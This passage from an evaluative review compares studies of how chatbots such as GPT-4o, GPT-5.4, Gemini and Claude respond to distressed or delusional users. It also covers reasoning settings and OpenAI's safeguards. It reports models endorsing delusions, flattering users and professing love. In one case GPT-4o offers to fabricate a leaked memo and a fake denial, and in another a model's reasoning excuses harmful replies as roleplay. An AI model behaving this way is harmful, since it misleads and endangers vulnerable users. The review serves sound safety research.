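| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 25.4% |
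| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |

OpenAI's models changed the most. GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in more than a third of its replies, and GPT-5.4 in about one in eighty. But GPT-4o was worse than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo, which endorsed delusions half as often. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as its predecessor, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than its own. The Flash-Lite result matters because developers of cheap companion apps are likely to choose small models.

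The last row is a misleading baseline that makes every tested model look good. Moore and colleagues picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so almost any new attempt would look better, even one by the same model. When they ran GPT-4o again, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of replies, compared with 85.4% in the original transcripts. GPT-4o's new replies are therefore the fairer standard for judging later models. Moore and colleagues point out that part of the difference may instead arise because the replay leaves out ChatGPT's own instructions and any memory it had of earlier conversations. If so, the test understates how often models reinforce delusions in the app.

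A model can rarely behave badly and still do little to protect users. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, endorsed few delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies. The percentages for discouraging self-harm should be interpreted carefully, because the judge scores every reply in the stretch. A good counsellor might urge someone to stay safe in one reply and ask what happened that day in the next, and would then score 50%. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70% of its replies, which doesn't mean that it failed three people in ten.

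The researchers also group the behaviours into categories, which can mislead. Their sycophancy category includes positive affirmation, and one reply that scored the full ten points for it congratulated a user on 30 days without a drink or drug, which few clinicians would object to. In another case, a user sent GPT-5.4 Mini romantic prose addressed to the chatbot. The model offered to continue it "in the same voice", and then did. It scored 0 for romantic interest because it presented the passage as a piece of writing. GPT-5.4 replied as the lover and scored 10. The user got much the same prose from both, so part of a model's score depends on how it frames its reply.

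GPT-5.4 did worse with longer histories. When the researchers placed another 350 messages from the same conversation before each stretch, the share of replies that discouraged self-harm fell from 70.0% to 58.9%. Only the longest conversations have that many earlier messages, so some of the drop may reflect which users remained in the sample. Length also seems to matter separately from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. In another analysis, which controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour being measured, each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour and 4 points less discouragement of harm.

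### Testing the app by hand

Moore's team reached every model through its API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT app. The researchers, mostly at Princeton University, had the model Kimi K2 play a user, starting from one of 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, grandiose beliefs and home-made science. For the app conversations, research assistants copied messages between Kimi and ChatGPT by hand. Each opening message was used with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the app, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

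Two research assistants graded each of the 1,120 replies for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3. Their grades for single behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and their totals for good and bad behaviour at 0.52, but the main results were the same with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's. The main weakness is the small sample of 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface.

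In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo as a thought experiment, then remarked that the result read like a real leak and proposed adding a fake official denial. The user would have ended up with invented evidence for a conspiracy theory. Transluce found the same drift into helping with a task, but there the task was writing a farewell note.

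GPT-5 was better but still flattered the user almost once per reply, more often than it pushed back. The two models referred users to help at similar rates but at different times. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn, then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end of the conversation. GPT-5's pattern is safer because a user who is still absorbed in a delusion after 15 turns needs help more than one who has just mentioned it.

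### Whether the app is safer than the API

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. OpenAI describes the API versions in this test as the models behind ChatGPT, so the gap presumably comes from what the app adds, such as hidden instructions and filters. For GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the app did slightly worse than the API.

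Transluce found that the apps are not generally safer than the API, apart from displaying banners with crisis resources. This finding covers only newer models, because the older generation was no longer available in the developers' apps and Transluce could test it only through the API. Kirgis and colleagues also found no safety advantage in the app for GPT-5, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Developers may now train into the model more of the protection they used to add around it, which could explain the difference between model generations, but neither study tests this.

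A banner telling users whom to call can help someone who is suicidal, but it does much less for someone who believes the chatbot is a trapped spirit and may see no reason to call anyone. Helping a user with delusions therefore depends almost entirely on the chatbot's reply.

GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, so API results overstate the improvement ChatGPT users saw. In the app, bad behaviour fell by a factor of three between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o was nearly twice as bad as in the app and GPT-5 was slightly better, which would make the fall about sixfold or more. Transluce's figures of 69% to 82% for older models also come from the API. If other apps reduced their models' bad behaviour as ChatGPT did, users started from a less dangerous point and saw a smaller improvement than those figures suggest.

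Kirgis and colleagues want developers to offer API access that behaves like the app. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has published a response from researchers who want the law to require this. Such access would save evaluators work because API tests can be automated, whereas the Princeton team had to copy 560 replies by hand to test two models in the app.

### Progress that can reverse

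All three studies found that OpenAI's newer models reinforce delusions much less than GPT-4o does. The user messages ranged from those of a curious seeker simulated by Kimi K2 to the real words of people who had been harmed. The studies also used different judges, including people in the Princeton study. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one simulator or one judge.

There is less evidence about other developers. Only Transluce tested a Claude model as old as Opus 4, so the evidence of improvement at Anthropic comes from a single study. In the replayed histories, one Google model improved and another got worse. Grok 4.20 is newer than GPT-4o but endorsed delusions far more often.

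The size of the improvement is harder to estimate, partly because Transluce reports the share of conversations and Moore and colleagues report the share of replies. A model that endorses a delusion in 12% of its replies would do so at least once in 72% of ten-reply conversations if its errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure lower, but a rate of 12% per reply can still mean worse behaviour than a rate of 36% per conversation.

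Using GPT-4o as the starting point also makes the newer models' progress look larger, because some of that progress reversed a decline from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Transluce's results can't show this decline because its oldest models date from May 2024, the month of GPT-4o's release, but the results from the replayed histories cover GPT-4 Turbo. On the four delusional behaviours combined, GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is less than a third of GPT-4o's 50.3%, but about half of GPT-4 Turbo's 32.3%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 Turbo both have sycophancy rates of about 21%.

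A model's behaviour can also change a great deal within one generation. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with an August test that used the same opening messages. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, so a change in the testing software is unlikely to be the cause. The timing fits the autumn update that OpenAI credited with a large improvement in sensitive conversations.

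Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make safety benchmarking practically pointless. Moore's team tested most of OpenAI's models in dated versions, which developers don't replace without notice, and Transluce can repeat its test with the same 157 users whenever a company updates its model. But a score for "GPT-5" with no date could describe either the August model or the October one.

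## The same model with more or less reasoning

Delusion reinforcement fell between GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, and its successors, most of which can reason. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and their results suggest that writing a chain of thought had little to do with the fall. GPT-4o showed the four delusional behaviours in 50.3% of its replies, while GPT-5.4 showed them in 15.6% with reasoning switched off and 13.0% with reasoning effort set to high. Training GPT-5.4 to reason may still have improved the replies it gives without reasoning, but we can't tell from this comparison.

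The Georgia Tech study did not compare the same model with more and less reasoning. Several later studies did, but few of them concern people in serious distress, and clinicians rarely did the scoring.

### Eleven models with reasoning on and off

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, ran the broadest test. They looked at a habit that MindEval's psychologists also complained about, which is offering solutions to someone who wants to be heard. GPT-5.5 played people dealing with problems such as grief, loneliness or trauma, in conversations of three turns. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the tested model's restraint in giving advice from 1 to 10. Eleven models went through the same scenarios with reasoning on and with it off:

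| Model | Change with reasoning on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.51 | +0.77 to +2.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.15 | +0.67 to +1.65 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.39 | −0.47 to +1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.33 | +0.08 to +0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.21 | −0.19 to +0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.13 | −0.56 to +0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.58 to +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | −0.54 to +0.03 |
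| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | −0.56 to +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.38 | −0.82 to +0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.55 | −1.41 to +0.33 |
| Average | +0.17 | −0.17 to +0.57 |

None of the six decreases is statistically significant. Three of the five increases are significant, while chance alone would usually produce no significant results in eleven tests. The average depends heavily on the top two models and falls to −0.09 without them. More reasoning hardly matters for most of these models, but it seems to help one or two a good deal.

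The interval for the average makes a typical loss of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, which is more informative than reporting only "no significant difference". Many current models score above 8 on this measure, so the limit at the top of the scale could obscure a gain but not a loss.

In an earlier version, Huang and colleagues reported that reasoning made models worse at holding back advice, because o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 below DeepSeek-V3.2, and a small GLM reasoning model scored 2.74 below its ordinary counterpart. They retracted the claim after running the on/off test. They were right to, because V3.2 can itself reason, and switching its reasoning on lowered its score by only 0.38 points. Most of R1's 1.92-point deficit must therefore come from other differences between the two models.

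The test has weaknesses. The judge was also one of the tested models, and three turns are too few for a model to lose track of much. No clinician checked the scores. When Huang and colleagues applied the same rubric to real support conversations, the scores agreed only weakly with the participants' own ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.15).

Adding an instruction to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, raised GPT-5.4's score by 2.10 points, whereas switching on its reasoning lowered it by 0.19. The same instruction raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points with Claude as the judge and by about 1.5 to 1.7 points with judges from two other developers. For a developer who wants a chatbot to give less unwanted advice, the instructions seem to be the best place to start.

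### Other switches and effort settings

*JaleesBench* (2026) tests whether AI assistants are good spiritual company. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 840 cases each with reasoning on, which changed no score by more than 0.05 compared with reasoning off. The reasoning setting did work, since Gemma 4, one of the three, failed a well-known trick question with it off and solved it with it on. The paper attributes the result to the models not recognising what the person needs, so more reasoning about the wrong thing doesn't change their advice. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

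Reasoning can also leave the total score unchanged while improving some skills and worsening others. *PerSo* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on scenarios in which one person tries to persuade another, and scored each skill separately. With reasoning on, the two larger models got better at reading emotion, by 5.5 and 7.75 percentage points, but all three got worse at reading intent, and the middle-sized one lost 7.25 points. *PerSo* suggests that emotion depends on subtle cues, which benefit from a slower reading. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) similarly found that reasoning slightly improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions but worsened simpler judgements about whether a review was positive. This evidence is weaker because the paper's averages seem to mix models that can switch reasoning on with models specially trained to reason.

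In the replayed conversations of people who had been harmed, high reasoning effort lowered GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −5.5 to 0.4). The rate of behaviours such as professing love for the user fell by 2.3 points (−4.3 to 0.0). Moore and colleagues reasonably conclude that more reasoning does not improve all behaviours uniformly, but both of these changes are in the right direction, and the data are compatible with high effort having cut delusional behaviour by a third. Each model answered each message only once, although McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs.

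Moore's team also compared low and high reasoning effort in Qwen3.5-397B and found small, mixed changes. But according to their cost figures, the model wrote about 13 million tokens (fragments of text) at each setting. The low setting seems to have barely reduced the model's reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

Switching reasoning off can also fail. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) states in its full title that models keep thinking when told not to. It compares the ordinary off switch with stronger measures, the strongest of which is to write the start of the answer for the model to complete. If a model keeps reasoning inside its reply, an on/off test will underestimate how much reasoning helps it.

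Stray reasoning could also make the reply itself worse, because a person in distress probably doesn't want to read it. In another part of their study, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen models leaked reasoning into their replies. If that happened here when reasoning was off, it would account for some of Qwen3.5-27B's large gain.

Transluce's fixed set of simulated users would work very well for comparing levels of reasoning effort, but its summary of findings includes no results on this.

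### Versions trained separately

MindEval, by Pombal and colleagues, compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, and here reasoning seems to hurt performance. The Thinking version averaged 2.82 out of 6 and the Instruct version 3.48, a statistically significant difference by the paper's own test. The Thinking version scored lower on every criterion, including by 0.45 points for assessing the patient and almost a full point for ethical conduct.

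Alibaba trained the two versions separately, so they may differ in tone, length and how readily they follow a therapist's role. The retraction by Huang and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about attributing such a gap to the chain of thought. MindEval's top four models all reason, which is also evidence against a general penalty for reasoning. The pair does show that a developer who picks the "thinking" version of a model, expecting it to be the better therapist, can end up with a worse one.

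Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, got the opposite result by doing the training themselves. The researchers, at Tencent, began with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without reasoning training. They had it talk with simulated users, each with a personality, a history, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the model playing the user worked out how the reply would have made that person feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation stopped when the user's goal was met, when the score hit zero or after ten turns. The reward for training was

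reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

Wang and colleagues trained some versions of a model to write down their thoughts before each reply, with no reward if they skipped this step, and others to reply directly. They trained both kinds with two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, which adjust a model in different ways in response to rewards. On a benchmark that uses the same emotion score, the original model averaged 13.3. With PPO, the version that replied directly reached 61.7 and the one that thought first reached 79.2. With GRPO, the gap was much smaller, at 68.3 against 72.0. The thinking versions were better at empathy and insight, while the others leaned towards practical action and tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

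The thinking and direct versions differed in their instructions as well as in reasoning. The thinking versions were told to use emotionally intelligent strategies, while the direct versions were told to give brief, casual replies with interjections, which could explain some of the difference in scores. DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in both training and testing by default, so a high score may partly mean that a model has learned the kinds of replies that DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. Still, the thinking versions also scored higher in ordinary small talk, which was not part of their training.

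### Scoring an interview

Rating someone's depression from a transcript is a different task from talking with them. *LLAMADRS*, by Kebe, Girard and colleagues, used 541 real interviews with psychiatric inpatients. Trained raters had scored ten symptoms in each interview, including sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts, from 0 to 6. The models had to reproduce these scores without asking the patients questions, and no patient read their output.

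The closest comparison, by Kebe and colleagues, uses two variants of one model, Qwen3 Next. When the prompt defined each symptom and gave scored examples, the standard variant was off by 0.88 points per symptom on average and the reasoning variant by 0.89. When they removed all of that guidance, the error rose to 1.15 for the standard variant but only 0.97 for the reasoning variant, so reasoning partly made up for the missing guidance.

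The pattern is the same for the overall depression score, which runs from 0 to 60. When the two variants estimated the total directly from the whole transcript, the standard variant was off by 8.9 points and the reasoning variant by 5.9. When they scored the ten symptoms separately and a program added up the scores, both were off by 4.3 points, so splitting up the task reduced the error more than reasoning did, and reasoning gave no further improvement.

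One of the Qwen3 reasoning models also failed to give a usable total for about 176 of the 541 interviews, largely because it reached its length limit while still reasoning. The nine standard models gave a usable total every time. An evaluator can raise the limit, but a chatbot service has to set one, and a user in distress would see an empty reply if the model reached it before answering.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is the weakest of these designs, because the extra instruction may change more than how much the model reasons. Reviewing earlier work on mental-health classification, Kebe and colleagues describe the gains from such prompts as modest and limited to particular datasets.

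The table puts the comparisons in rough order of how well they isolate reasoning, leaving out the eleven models above:

| Design | Model | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off and on | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spiritual company | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Off and on | GLM-5.1 | Spiritual company | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Off and on | Gemma 4 31B | Spiritual company | −0.34 | −0.30 |
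| Off and on | Qwen3.5-397B | Reading emotion | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| Off and on | Qwen3.5-35B | Reading emotion | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| Off and on | Qwen3.5-35B | Reading intent | 73.8% | 66.5% |
| Off and high effort | GPT-5.4 | Delusional behaviour (lower is better) | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| Low and high effort | Qwen3.5-397B | Endorsing a delusion (lower is better) | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Trained separately | Qwen2.5-7B with PPO | User's final emotion (0–100) | 61.7 | 79.2 |
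| Trained separately | Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO | User's final emotion (0–100) | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Trained separately | Qwen3-235B | MindEval average (1–6) | 3.48 | 2.82 |
| Trained separately | Qwen3 Next, full guidance | Error per symptom (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Trained separately | Qwen3 Next, no guidance | Error per symptom (lower is better) | 1.15 | 0.97 |

### How reasoning could help

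The best-supported benefit of reasoning is that it helps models keep track of what a user said earlier. In the long Chinese dialogues that Ye and colleagues used, switching reasoning on helped all five models. Those dialogues involved everyday tasks, but the same skill might help a model connect hints that a distressed user drops many messages apart. Most tests involving distressed users are too short to show whether it does. Reasoning doesn't always help, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 struggled as much as other models when Laban and colleagues split tasks over several messages.

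Reasoning might also help a model notice unstated risk. The gains in reading emotion support this, but recognizing a hint about suicide depends partly on reading intent, which the Qwen3.5 models do less well with reasoning on.

A third possibility is that a reasoning model checks its planned reply against safety rules. In the replayed conversations, Qwen3.5-397B did refer to safety policies in its chains of thought, but it often used them to excuse a harmful reply by classifying the conversation as roleplay or creative writing. In one exchange about AI sentience, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

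### How reasoning could hurt

The on/off tests give little support to the common worry that reasoning pushes a model towards a solution before it has understood the problem. Reasoning didn't reliably make models advise too soon, and in the Tencent experiment the versions without thinking leaned more towards action.

Reasoning models may also write too much. Laban and colleagues found that they wrote longer replies than other models, and in MindEval, average scores were higher when replies were shorter. But Laban and colleagues compared different models, so their result doesn't show that turning reasoning on makes a given model's replies longer.

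The most serious concern is that a model will start from a false belief and build on it. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that emotional content swayed Qwen3's choices more when the model reasoned, and that the effect grew with the length of the reasoning. The paper suggests that a small early bias accumulates as the model reasons. That is plausible, but the correlation with length could instead arise because difficult cases produce both long reasoning and mistakes. Kebe and colleagues found that models made their largest errors on the cases where they typically reasoned longest, even though, for a given patient and symptom, longer reasoning than usual went with smaller errors.

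Finally, the problem may be how models are trained to reason, rather than reasoning itself. Developers train reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, so this training doesn't reward a model for letting someone finish a story. This would explain why some separately trained reasoning models do badly in supportive conversations, while switching reasoning on in one model changes little. It also fits the Tencent result, where thinking helped once the reward depended on how the user felt. Pombal and colleagues suggest that models may need reasoning training aimed at therapy skills. This is promising, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same model with everything else held constant.

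### One message and two lines of reasoning

The amount of reasoning may matter less than where it starts. In an invented example, a man writes at one in the morning: "I've worked out why I can't sleep. My manager hides messages to me in the staff rota. I'm staying up to decode them all. Can you make me a table?"

*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) has models reason about four things before they reply: the person's situation, their thoughts, their feelings, and how to support them. A model could complete all four steps by concluding that the man is being harassed at work, that he thinks the rota contains the proof, that he feels angry and determined, and that he needs help organising his evidence. Its reply would then offer columns for the date, the wording and the likely meaning.

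It could also complete them like this. The man hasn't been sleeping and plans to stay up again. He is certain of something that would be strange for a manager to do, and he is probably frightened. He needs rest and company more than a table, so the reply says that this sounds exhausting and asks how many nights he has been awake and whether he could talk to someone he trusts.

Both lines of reasoning are orderly and consider his feelings, but one starts by assuming that his account is true and the other starts by assuming only that he believes it. More reasoning after that first step would only improve the table in the first reply.

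Even the second line of reasoning might not be what produced the reply. In the experiments on shortened and altered chains of thought, a model's answer often stayed the same when its reasoning was changed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a related result from outside mental health. Three Claude models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources with impossible statistics almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, as long as the methods sounded respectable. Switching reasoning on didn't correct this error. A developer who reads the chain of thought to check on a conversation like the man's should therefore read the reply as well.

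### Diagnosis, risk, rapport and delusions

For diagnosis, reasoning helps most when a model has to work out the criteria itself. A clinical service can supply the criteria, as Kebe and colleagues did, and get about the same accuracy from a cheaper and faster model. Their result applies only to scoring a finished interview. When the model conducts the interview, its accuracy also depends on which questions it asks, and none of these comparisons tests whether reasoning improves those questions.

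The evidence is most limited on suicide risk. In the scored interviews, the reasoning variant of Qwen3 Next was slightly less accurate about suicidal thoughts than the standard one, with an average error of 0.69 points compared with 0.62. In the replayed conversations, high reasoning effort raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies that discouraged self-harm from 70.0% to 71.1%. Those conversations come from six people, so this increase is weak evidence about whether more reasoning helps.

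Better detection of risk might not change much. On VERA-MH, models almost always detected the risk, but about half the time their replies included no question about it. The important comparison is how often the same model's replies include such a question with reasoning on and off. OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, so the result would be useful immediately.

Holding back advice is the only rapport skill that researchers have tested across many models, and ordinary reasoning makes little difference to it on average. Reasoning trained on users' reactions may make more difference. Apps can also show the reasoning to users, and tests that look only at the reply don't measure the effect of this. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that whether people see a chatbot's thinking, and how it is framed, changes how empathetic, warm and competent the chatbot seems to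 them.

Building rapport can conflict with resisting delusions. A reward based on the user's final mood would favour agreeing with the man about the rota, because agreement would please him. Wang and colleagues' benchmark would score that as a success, so a developer using their method would need a separate test for delusion reinforcement.

How often a model endorses delusions depends far more on the choice of model than on the reasoning effort setting. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies with no reasoning and in 0.2% at high effort. Qwen3.5-397B did so in about 19% of its replies at low effort and 20% at high effort.

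## How ChatGPT and the law treat users in distress

In September 2025, OpenAI decided to send distressed ChatGPT users to a reasoning model. A month later, it sent most of them to a faster model instead.

### From a reasoning model to a faster one

OpenAI had recently added a router to ChatGPT, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model during a conversation. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking. It would do so whichever model the user had picked.

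OpenAI's two reasons were that reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick into breaking them. These are good reasons to expect fewer forbidden replies, but much weaker evidence that a reasoning model would be better at supporting someone, since a reply can obey every rule and still offer five solutions to a person who wanted to be heard.

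By late September, OpenAI was testing the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it worked message by message and switched models only temporarily. A user could therefore get replies from two models in one conversation. The router also had to detect distress before switching, so a user who only hinted at it might have stayed with the fast model.

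OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the plan changed on 3 October. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant, the faster model, to recognise and respond to distress, and said it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions. The router would therefore send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that users got help sooner. The change applied to users who had chosen automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. Those who had chosen a reasoning model presumably kept it.

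The notes include no scores to support the claim that the two models were equally good. If the claim is correct, it fits the matched comparisons of reasoning, in which training and instructions usually mattered more than a chain of thought. If two models reply equally well, the faster one is better for someone in a crisis.

How ChatGPT now handles users in distress is less clear. OpenAI removed both versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and by May the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. In October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paying users moved to GPT-6 Sol and free users to GPT-6 Luna. The announcement describes reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High but no separate route for distress, so a distressed user may not get a reply from a reasoning model.

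GPT-6 can also begin answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. This is convenient for most questions, but when a user writes about suicide, they might read the opening lines before the model has connected the warning signs.

A model's thinking time can change while its name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two GPT-5.2 Thinking settings because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the time for a third setting by accident and restored it in February. Anyone who tests reasoning in the app therefore needs to record the date as well as the model and the setting.

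### The October 2025 update

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the update that made GPT-5 Instant the destination for distressed users. They wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies and rated their safety. OpenAI published three kinds of results for each of three areas, the last of which is emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT that crowds out other people or obligations:

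| | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that complied with OpenAI's policy, scored automatically (August GPT-5 → October GPT-5) | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Estimated reduction in non-compliant replies in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

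The rows have different baselines. heise's *ChatGPT* points out that OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o in one place and with the earlier GPT-5 in another, without explaining why. The clinicians' figures are also relative, so they don't show how often the new model still gives undesired replies. A 39% reduction could mean that these fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

The clinicians' ratings are hard to reconcile with the automated scores. If the clinicians had objected to 8% of the new model's replies in mental-health conversations, as the automated judge did, a 39% reduction would mean they had objected to only 13% of GPT-4o's. The August version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the automated test, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4o was so much better than its successor. More likely, the clinicians saw different conversations or were stricter than the judge. Either way,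 the automated score of 92% shouldn't be read as the share of replies that clinicians would approve.

The 27% is also a poor guide to how bad the earlier model was. OpenAI built the new tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Those models were bound to score badly, like the original chatbots in the replayed conversations. This choice of cases may explain some of the jump to 92%, but it can't explain all of it, because independent tests also found a large improvement.

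Clinicians' ratings comparing the new model with the August version of GPT-5 on a random sample of difficult conversations would have settled much of this.

### What a score against a company's own policy can show

The automated judge in these tests checks whether a reply contains anything that OpenAI's policy disallows. OpenAI can use the results to compare two versions of a model on the same cases and see whether its training worked or the new version got worse. For example, OpenAI found that its GPT-Live-1 voice model scored 0.96 on self-harm, up from 0.89 for the older voice mode, but 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88, a decline it would have missed if it had measured only self-harm.

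But a reply can comply with the policy and still be poor. With the October update, OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In it, ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, states plainly that nothing outside can insert or steal thoughts, and suggests talking to a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. This is clearly better than agreeing, but the reply is more than 300 words long, with headings, bullet points and five calming exercises, for someone who has just begged for help. ChatGPT never asks whether the user is safe, has slept or is alone. MindEval's psychologists criticised other models for giving patients too much to process, and might well have criticised this reply too.

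Companies also write and revise the policies themselves. On the day OpenAI published these results, it expanded its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to cover signs of delusion and mania. It has since added principles for teenagers and guidance on false premises. These changes seem sensible, but scores of 92% in 2025 and 92% in 2026 may measure compliance with different rules. The scores also don't show whether the rules are right, since the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about which replies were desirable.

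OpenAI tests more than single messages. In its system card for GPT-5.1, it describes its toughest tests as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. It also measures behaviour in real use, which shows how common a problem is but depends on detecting the relevant conversations. If a detector misses users who only hint at suicide, the estimated 65% reduction doesn't cover them. By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* listed MentalHealthBench and a test with adversarial simulated users among its safety evaluations.

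### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic published similar figures in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). When a single message showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In multi-turn conversations, the newer model responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older one in 56%. Single-message tests alone would have shown almost none of this improvement and few of the remaining failures.

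Anthropic also had its models take over older conversations that had already gone in a bad direction. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 70% of these conversations and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Newer Claude models have since replaced both.

None of this shows whether Claude or ChatGPT is safer. Anthropic's 86% and OpenAI's 91% come from different conversations, rules and judges, and each company selected its own cases for difficulty. If OpenAI had chosen slightly harder ones, the same model would have scored lower.

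Tests by outsiders are a better guide for comparisons that include Google. Transluce ran models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic through the same conversations. When it replayed conversations of people who had been harmed, Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.7 in between.

Outside testers have been more critical of how chatbots treat teenagers. In its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots an unacceptable risk for mental-health support, although it found they had improved at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content. It gave the new ChatGPT for Teens the same rating in October 2026, as Bonifacic reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

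### Safeguards outside the reply

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to carry warnings from one conversation to another. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a separate model writes when a user shows signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a later conversation raises a serious concern. For example, a user might write on Monday that she can't go on, then open a new chat on Thursday with a question that would seem harmless on its own. Without the note, the model would have no reason to treat her question differently from anyone else's.

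The idea resembles the recap in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which also gathered scattered disclosures in one place and helped chatbots recognise suicide risk. OpenAI reports that its changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

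The notes can also be wrong. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Unlike a mistake in an ordinary reply, a mistaken note could make the chatbot wary of a user across several conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats. This suggests that the notes don't make replies worse for the typical user, but it doesn't rule out harm to the few with a false note.

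*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another safeguard, an option for adults to name someone whom OpenAI may alert. The contact must accept within a week. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, ideally within an hour. The alert gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

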